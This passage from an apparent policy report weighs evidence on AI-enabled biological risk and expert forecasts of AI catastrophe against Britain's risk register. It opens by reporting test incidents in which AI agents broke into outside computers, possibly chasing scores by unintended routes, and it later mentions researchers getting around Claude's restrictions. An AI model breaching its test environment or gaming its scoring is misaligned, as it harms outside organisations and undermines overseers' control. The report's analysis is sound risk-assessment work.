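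The break-ins are weaker evidence about propensity. An agent might have treated the outside computers as part of the exercise, or pursued a high score by a route its testers had not intended. Neither explanation requires a lasting goal of escaping human control, but an agent can cause serious damage without one, and the affected organizations suffered a break-in either way. Assessors would need the agents' full records to decide between the explanations, and much of that information belongs to the companies.

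The incidents also depended on failures in the barriers around the tests, which let the agents reach outside computers. A government that examined only the models would miss such failures, just as a laboratory inspector who studied only the virus would miss a broken door seal. Testing institutes could also examine the companies' test environments and record near misses as aviation authorities do.

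People were able to regain control, so none of these incidents was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. No one can calculate a rate from a few disclosed cases without knowing how many agents companies run, for how long, and how many incidents go unnoticed. But the incidents weaken one argument for leaving loss of control out of Britain's National Risk Register, which is that a department would have no precedent on which to base a scenario. Officials could now start from a real incident and ask how much damage a similar one might do if it took longer to stop.

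## Whether AI makes biological catastrophe more likely

AI could contribute to a biological catastrophe without anyone losing control of it, by helping people make a weapon they could not have made alone. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) separates two routes. A chatbot could explain known techniques and help with planning, or specialized biological software could help someone design something new. The first route mainly affects how many people could cause an outbreak, while the second could also affect how bad the worst outbreak would be. Most uplift studies concern the first, probably because recruiting students for a study is easier than testing a design that is too dangerous to build.

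### How assessors measure uplift

An uplift study compares people who have an AI system with similar people who have only ordinary tools, usually the internet. If the researchers assign people to the two groups at random, a difference in results too large to be chance is probably the effect of the AI. The conclusions a study can support depend on the tasks it gives participants.

| Task | What it can show | What it leaves out |
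|---|---|---|
| Write a plan for an attack | Whether AI helps people find and organize information | Whether anybody could carry out the plan |
| Answer questions or solve problems on a computer | Whether AI improves knowledge and analysis | Manual skill, equipment and materials |
| Do safe laboratory work that resembles the dangerous kind | Whether AI helps with the physical steps | Getting materials, avoiding detection and releasing a pathogen |

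The early studies of written plans found that AI helped little. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 improved their accuracy slightly at most, by an amount that chance could explain. RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

Anthropic later ran a similar trial with its own model, Claude. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used Claude with its safeguards removed, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Outside grading is better than grading by the company itself, but a trial with groups this small can reliably detect only a very large effect. The institute listed no such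 trial for the six other developers it examined.

AI greatly improves novices' performance on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. However, the AI models often did better alone than the novices did using them.

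Researchers can also test a model without human participants. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A result like this measures how well a model answers questions, but not what a beginner could do with its help.

### The laboratory trial

Until 2025, published laboratory studies of uplift were small. One pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with people who had only the internet. The largest public trial came next, from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance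 on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Their five tasks together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that is not known to cause disease.

The researchers randomly gave 77 of the novices access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

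Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did slightly worse, but two more successes would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

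The team combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62, so it includes both no effect and a doubling, which most biosecurity officials would consider serious. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and novices, but it does not show whether there was a smaller but still meaningful one. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

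The same statistical model estimates that success at the whole core sequence is only 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each of the three core tasks would give a misleading figure of almost 2.9, partly because people's results on different tasks are not independent. Someone who does well at one laboratory task will probably do well at the next.

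Some results suggested that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The weak effect is often attributed to laboratory work's dependence on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising, but that seems to be only part of the explanation. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The distinction matters for predictions because developers can probably correct a model's mistakes sooner than they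 can give a beginner practical laboratory skill.

The trial cannot answer the question for later models. Participants began with systems available in June 2025 and received GPT-5 only in August, in the trial's last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September 2026, still relies on this trial for its account of novices in the laboratory.

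The conditions were also easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. The researchers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training or a skilled partner.

Uplift trials also cannot measure how many people would try to cause an epidemic. Suppose two groups a year make a serious attempt and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, so the total chance is about 0.2 per cent a year. If AI multiplied each group's chance by 1.4, the total would rise to 0.28 per cent. If AI also made the project look easier, so that six groups tried, the total would be about 0.84 per cent. In this example the increase in attempts raises the total more than the uplift does, and assessors would have to learn about that increase from intelligence or police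 work.

### What official assessments say

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Department of Homeland Security to report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the report in April 2024, and the department published it in June. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), officials warned that AI could give hostile actors an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks".

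The department did not treat AI alone as sufficient for an attack. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) notes that attackers would still have difficulty getting into a laboratory, although "cloud labs", which carry out experiments for remote customers, could let them work unnoticed. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* explains that officials also connected the danger to weaknesses in existing rules on biological and chemical security. This framing is useful because a government can strengthen those rules without knowing exactly how much AI helps an attacker.

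The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) examines the second route, specialized software. It points out that biological AI models learn from existing experimental data. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 known structures. Models have little to learn from where data are scarce, and a blog post about the report, also titled *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), quotes the report committee's view that current models have a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease.

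The committee therefore preferred an "if-then" approach, in which officials would watch for particular developments and respond if they occurred, rather than blanket restrictions, according to another post, *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025). The National Academies' 2018 table of scientific obstacles worked in much the same way. A response may come too late if it takes two years to agree on, since anyone can copy software in an afternoon.

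Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have since used AI to design complete virus genomes, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses infect bacteria, not people. The experiment weakens any claim that AI cannot help design a working virus, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could predict the course of a human disease, which was the committee's main doubt.

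In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues are similarly cautious about biological misuse. They report that AI systems can provide expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out their models helping novices build weapons. They also find it hard to judge how much the material obstacles still hold attackers back. The laboratory trial, which appeared the same month as their report, did not remove that uncertainty.

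In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* also reports that testers at the AI Security Institute found that models had become better at biology questions but still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish.

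None of these bodies gives a probability that AI will lead to a biological catastrophe. They agree that the danger is growing and that an attacker needs more than information.

### Developers' thresholds

AI companies have to make a more definite decision than governments, because they must choose a model's safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the summary of the policy in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

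In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also applied the CB-1 safeguards to the later Claude Sonnet 5.5. Neither decision proves that the model can do what the CB-1 threshold describes, because a company may sensibly apply safeguards when it cannot show that a model falls below a threshold.

Anthropic had made a similar decision in 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone seeking a weapon. Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial, which found no significant effect. The two results are compatible because Anthropic asked whether it could exclude a dangerous effect, while the researchers asked whether they could demonstrate one. The trial's interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, is too wide to support either conclusion.

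The second threshold, CB-2, matters more for existential risk because a new pathogen might lack the known limits of existing ones. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic had meanwhile changed the wording of CB-2. The earlier version covered models that could help expert teams with moderate resources. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the new version requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on an ordinary reading the new threshold is harder to reach, because a model could help an expert team a great deal before it could replace the best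 specialists.

Outsiders can check only some of the evidence. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's CB-2 decision on the later Mythos 5.1, noted that the decision depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. These are probably more realistic than automated tests, but they are hard for others to repeat, and a company under pressure to release a model has less time for them.

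Companies can also see how people use their products. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which draws on a *Guardian* article. Some of the researchers had got around Claude's restrictions. Anthropic did not claim that the researchers meant harm, and legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics.

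These users were already scientists, which fits an argument in the same article by Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and security at King's College London, that AI amplifies existing expertise. If she is right, trials with novices miss the people AI could help most. A similar trial with trained biologists would then be more informative about the worst outcomes, but it would also be more dangerous to run and publish.

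### What experts expected AI to change

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 successful general forecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3 per cent. That rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI had gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, those rates mean a chance of about 3 per cent and 14 per cent respectively.

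The assumption was plausible, since o3 had already outperformed most individual virologists on questions of this kind. A team is harder to match than an individual, but AI was at least close to matching one.

The institute also asked about safeguards. If governments made checks on synthetic DNA orders mandatory and companies protected their models well against misuse, the median expert thought the risk would fall back to about 0.4 per cent, which would remove most of the added danger. But this estimate assumes that both measures work, and a company's safeguards do not protect a model that anyone can download and alter.

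Parry, Williams and colleagues tested such judgements in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by asking 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

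The forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after learning the results. Their median rose to 0.7 per cent when they considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. By contrast, experts in the 2025 study had raised their estimate fivefold because of abilities that included a high score on a written test. The people and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 1.5 per cent figure may depend too much on test scores.

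The individual forecasts behind the medians also varied widely. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance of an outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. A toll of 100,000 deaths is also only a hundredth of the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe that Sundaram and Mani found in the literature. These studies give no estimate of how AI affects the chance of a pandemic that threatens civilization.

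### A risk with two owners

In Britain, the health department is responsible for pandemic risk, but the best evidence on how AI affects biological attacks comes from the technology department's testers. If they report that a model is better at answering biology questions, someone still has to decide whether to change the likelihood score for an attack in the national risk register. The public documents do not explain how that decision is made.

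On 24 October 2026 the government announced a body that will work on both subjects. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent, non-profit laboratory with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely as computing, credits and access to their models. Its first projects will be to detect outbreaks early and to develop vaccines and treatments faster. Both would help against disease of any origin, but neither will show how much AI helps an attacker. If the laboratory later takes on that question, it will study the products of companies that supply up to two-thirds of its announced resources.

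Responsibility is more scattered in the United States. The 2024 report came from the Department of Homeland Security. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra says the federal government developed its ability to test AI models for national security risks at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where she led that work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no single federal law that governs biological safety and security, and none that gives anyone broad authority to regulate AI.

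Two American policies from 2026 regulate laboratory work and materials more tightly than computation. In July the White House restricted high-risk research on pathogens, including laboratory work based on a computer-generated design. It did not prohibit purely computational research, such as building the software that produces the design, unless a country or organization of concern takes part. In November it required anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check the customer and the order.

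The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models. This may be appropriate, because a biological design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it. But the rule applies only where there is federal funding, which an attacker is unlikely to seek. The policy therefore falls short of the mandatory checks that the experts in the 2025 study assumed when they estimated the risk at about 0.4 per cent. A group of scientists, AI companies and biotechnology firms asked Congress earlier in the year to make such checks compulsory.

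## Official conclusions beside expert probability estimates

None of the official bodies described so far has published a probability that AI or an engineered pathogen will end humanity. Academics, AI researchers and professional forecasters have published many. The group estimates for this century range from one in ten thousand to one in five, depending on the danger and on who is asked, so they vary too much to simply substitute for official estimates. They can still show what officials might mean by a phrase such as "low-probability", and how much its meaning depends on the event and the period.

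### Who has put numbers on extinction

The most thorough attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events over months or a few years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then debated them in groups that mixed experts and superforecasters, revising their numbers throughout. They typically spent dozens of hours on this. The organizers could not wait until 2100 to judge accuracy, so on long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled participants would answer.

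In the tournament, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. Participants debated the AI questions at length. The organizers asked the equivalent questions about pathogens only in short surveys before and after the tournament, because a written argument might have given somebody a dangerous idea. Williams reports the answers in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

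AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions have hardly changed, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One asks for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no deadline and includes outcomes that people survive, so it is closer to Bostrom's definition of existential risk than to Congress's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the 2023 result as a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

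AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median was 10 per cent and the mean 18 per cent, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The median doubled in a little over a year, while the mean rose by less than two points. The doubling may overstate the change in opinion, because respondents favour round numbers and a few changed minds near the middle can move the median from 5 to 10.

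In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. His figures are one person's judgement, and he discussed them with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

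The newest estimates come from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe on the tournament's scale. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the overall medians.

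| Estimate | Date | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | AI 10%; engineered pandemic 3.3%; natural pandemic 0.01% |
| Tournament | 2022 | Experts / superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | AI 3% / 0.38%; engineered pathogen 1% / 0.01% |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any date | 5% |
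| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| Standing panel | May–June 2026 | AI experts / superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 5% / 2.4% |

### The forecasts on the British scale

The lowest likelihood band in Britain's National Risk Register ends at 0.2 per cent over five years. To put a forecast for 2100 on that scale, one can start by assuming that the chance is the same every year. The tournament ended late in 2022, which left about 78 years. If P is the chance of the event by the end of 2100, then

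Chance in five years = 1 − (1 − P)^(5/78)

Here 1 − P is the chance of reaching 2100 without the event, and raising it to the power 5/78 gives the chance of getting through any five of the 78 years without it. For the experts' 3 per cent, the five-year risk is 1 − 0.97^0.064, or just under 0.2 per cent.

| Event | Group | Chance by 2100 | Chance in five years | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | Experts | 3% | 0.195% | 1, at the upper edge |
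| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.02% | 1 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | Experts | 1% | 0.06% | 1 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.0006% | 1 |
| Catastrophe from AI | Experts | 12% | 0.8% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.14% | 1 |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | Experts | 3% | 0.195% | 1, at the upper edge |
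| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

An official who accepted the experts' figures in full could therefore still call any of these events "low-probability", as *Global Trends 2040* did, and be correct on the register's terms. But that depends on the five-year window. A child born in Britain in 2022 can expect to live until about 2100, and the experts put the chance of extinction from AI over that lifetime at 3 per cent. A low probability is also no reason to leave the events out of the register, which already seems to include an attack with an impact of 5 and a likelihood in the lowest band.

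The result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant yearly chance. Someone who expects the most dangerous period to come soon, while AI is improving quickly and safeguards are immature, would assign more of the risk to the next five years. If s is the share of the whole risk that falls in those years, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − P)^s.

| Share of the risk in the next five years | If the chance by 2100 is 3% | If the chance by 2100 is 12% |
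|---|---|---|
| 6.4% (constant yearly chance) | 0.2%, band 1 | 0.8%, band 2 |
| 25% | 0.8%, band 2 | 3.1%, band 3 |
| 50% | 1.5%, band 3 | 6.2%, band 4 |

In the last case, a catastrophe from AI would fall in the same likelihood band as the register's pandemic. Two people who agree that the chance by 2100 is 12 per cent could still give it scores two bands apart.

The forecasters' figures for earlier dates show which pattern they expect. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 per cent, about a two-hundredth of their figure for 2100, so they placed almost all of the danger in later decades. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave 0.1 per cent by 2030, ten times as much, although their figure for 2100 was nearly the same as in 2022. The median AI expert on the panel gave 0.3 per cent by 2030, which is in band 2 and is almost exactly what a constant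 yearly chance would produce.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the panel's estimates under different assumptions about AI progress. The median expert's estimate for 2030 is 0.08 per cent if AI is then only a capable assistant, and 1 per cent if it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Adjusted to five years, these estimates fall in bands 1 and 3. To score the risk, a department would first have to judge how fast AI will improve, and the British risk assessments do not include such a judgement.

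### Comparing claims about the same danger

Experts in the tournament seem less worried about pandemics than the British government. Participants estimated the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. For natural pathogens, the median biorisk expert gave 8.14 per cent and the median superforecaster 3.63 per cent. For engineered ones, they gave 10.25 and 4 per cent. If these are chances by 2100, the combined figures come to roughly 1.2 per cent in any five years for the experts and 0.5 per cent for the superforecasters. British officials give 5–25 per cent to a pandemic that would kill 1.25 per cent of the country.

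Part of this difference comes from the official assumption that nobody does anything to slow the disease. The forecasters were predicting what would happen allowing for vaccines and quarantines, and Williams reports that most of them cited modern medicine as a reason to go below the historical rate. But even the historical rate that teams used most often, 0.3 to 0.35 per cent a year, comes to under 2 per cent over five years. The comparison adds to the suspicion that officials estimated the chance of any serious pandemic and gave that figure for a very severe one.

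Official and outside views of the balance between natural and engineered disease are quite close. RAND's researchers expected natural pandemics to remain the greater risk for the next decade and the two risks to be roughly equal by 2100. The superforecasters' totals for the two risks over the whole period are about equal, so if they share RAND's view of the next decade, they must expect engineered pathogens to overtake natural ones well before the end of the century. The biorisk experts consider engineered pathogens the greater risk. They put the chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity at 3 per cent for engineered pathogens and 0.85 per cent for natural ones.

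In October 2023, British officials and AI researchers also gave similar assessments of AI, though their different wording makes this hard to see. The Government Office for Science wrote that many experts thought an existential threat "highly unlikely" but that there was insufficient evidence to rule it out. The median answer in AI Impacts' survey, conducted that same month, was 5 per cent. On the scale the government published with its assessment, 5 per cent is at the top of "remote chance", which is a lower probability than "highly unlikely". Officials therefore did not understate what researchers believed, but they left out the number, and a minister might react differently to "cannot rule it out" than to one in twenty.

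Officials have continued to leave out a probability as more estimates have appeared. The RAND team described pathways instead, and Britain's Cabinet Office gives AI no score because it counts as a chronic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the 2023 survey but adopts no probability of its own. Its judgement that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control is compatible with the panel's estimate of 0.3 per cent by 2030 if a chance of about one in 330 counts as "no immediate risk".

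### Why the rankings differ

British and Swiss officials put pandemics at or near the top of their rankings and do not rank AI. The tournament's participants ranked AI above engineered pathogens. Williams found that every group, including experts outside biorisk, thought pathogens were less likely than the other two human-made dangers, AI and nuclear war, to cause either a catastrophe or extinction.

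Much of this disagreement disappears once the events are separated by size. A national register covers diseases that kill perhaps one person in a hundred, and pandemics of that kind have happened before. The tournament's extinction question covers events that leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction at about 1/6 of the chance of a catastrophe for AI, 1/80 for engineered pathogens and 1/550 for natural ones. These are ratios of medians, so they are only a rough guide to what any individual believed. They still suggest that superforecasters expected a disease to run out of victims or meet resistance long before it killed everyone, but thought an AI system might keep killing.

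The biorisk experts did not share this view of engineered disease. They put the chance of extinction at a third of the chance of a catastrophe, slightly higher than the quarter that AI experts gave for AI. This is the largest disagreement in the tournament's results on biology. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred for extinction and a factor of four for catastrophe. The disagreement is about whether anybody could design a pathogen without the limits of natural ones, a question that the National Academies and Anthropic have left open.

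Estimates of AI risk also depend on how catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 study in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks over three rounds. They judged that, if governments and companies added no new safeguards, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. That would be at least band 4 on the British scale and more than thirty times what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected, but the panel was considering the deaths of over 800 million people.

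Even so, the two sets of estimates are hard to reconcile. The panel was also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of this happening by 2031 at about one in four at most. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing something worse, the chance of at least one such event would be 85 per cent. The figures are consistent only if the 18 risks overlap heavily, so that one disaster would count under many headings, or if a few very high answers raised the averages. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes its values as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and this comparison supports reading them that way.

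### How much weight the numbers can bear

These surveys do not sample experts at random. The tournament's organizers recruited partly through organizations that work on existential risk. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Only 14 experts specialized in biological risk. Eight of them were graduate students, and only seven of the 14 completed the final survey. Their median estimate of 1 per cent for extinction from an engineered pathogen is therefore one person's answer, the fourth highest of seven.

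Self-selection can skew survey estimates in either direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that when organizers of a public event at Harvard put a version of the AI Impacts question to their audience, the average answer was 50.5 per cent. AI Impacts has a far broader sample, but only about a tenth of the people it contacted for its latest survey replied, and worried researchers may be more likely to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility of the opposite bias, since people who choose a career in AI probably expect good things from it.

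The experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe fell from 12 per cent in the tournament to 5 per cent on the 2026 panel. AI advanced enormously in those four years, which is unlikely to have reassured the people who study it. The estimate more likely fell because the institute asked different people, in slightly different words, so the fall may be the clearest sign of how much recruitment matters.

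The wording of a question can have a surprisingly large effect on the estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which some researchers were asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the question about AI advances in general. The more specific outcome cannot be more likely, because the general question already includes it. Perhaps describing how the disaster could happen made it easier to imagine. The same survey gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of every occupation being fully automated only by 2116.

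Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent when the institute asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave very small ones as examples. Experts are presumably harder to sway, but nobody has shown that they are unaffected, and the tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 per cent.

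Some answers also seem inconsistent. The median biorisk expert did not expect any biological attack to kill more than 100,000 people before 2050, yet put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing at least 80 million by 2100 at 10.25 per cent. Both answers could hold if the danger comes after 2050, or from accidents rather than attacks. Williams suggests that respondents may not have connected their overall estimates to the specific ways a disaster could happen, or that they had in mind an AI system releasing the pathogen.

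Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views over four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. If each side had held evidence that the other lacked, the discussion should have narrowed the gap between them. It seems more likely that they started from different assumptions about how powerful AI would become, which no fact available in 2022 could settle.

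The Forecasting Research Institute then asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their estimates closer, but the best they found would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent, which suggests that the sceptics mostly doubted the danger would arrive this century.

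Checking the groups' shorter-term forecasts might help in choosing between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI, and the superforecasters did worse. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the actual outcome, and experts 24.6 per cent.

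This weakens the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, since some of those estimates rested on the belief that AI would not become very capable. It does not show that the experts' estimates are right, because predicting a test score is different from predicting whether a capable system will kill people. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Forecasters who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long-term risks.

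The long-range forecasts will never be properly tested. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that if humanity survives to 2100, this will hardly help to decide between someone who put the risk at 3 per cent and someone who put it at 0.4 per cent. An observer who at first thought the two equally credible would, after 78 years of survival, be only 50.7 per cent confident in the lower figure.

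### Whether governments should use them

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the tournament, argued that policy debates in such a complicated field need a published reference set of probabilities, so that people can say whether they are more or less worried than those numbers imply and explain why. A phrase such as "cannot rule it out" is too vague for a critic to dispute. Officials would also have to decide which event they mean in order to write the question, and most of the confusion described above comes from their not having done so.

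The estimates may also be good enough for some decisions despite their faults. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI, spread evenly until 2100, is a yearly chance of about one in 20,000. In a country of 69 million people, that is some 3,400 expected deaths a year, around twice as many as die on British roads. The experts' 3 per cent comes to 27,000. Either estimate would give a government reason to spend a good deal on the problem, if it knew of measures that worked, so it would not need to decide which group was right. Both groups seem to have recognised this, since each gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars among the main existential risks.

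The choice of group matters for extinction from an engineered pathogen, because the superforecasters' figure implies about 90 expected British deaths a year and the experts' almost 9,000. But a health minister could reasonably set extinction aside and justify the same laboratories, vaccines and DNA checks by the much more likely epidemics that kill thousands or millions. Some measures against loss of control of AI can't be justified by smaller, better-documented disasters in this way, so the argument for acting on AI depends more heavily on the disputed numbers.

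Critics object that the figures are not evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that claims of imminent extinction are not detailed enough to test (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Even some people who give high estimates partly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

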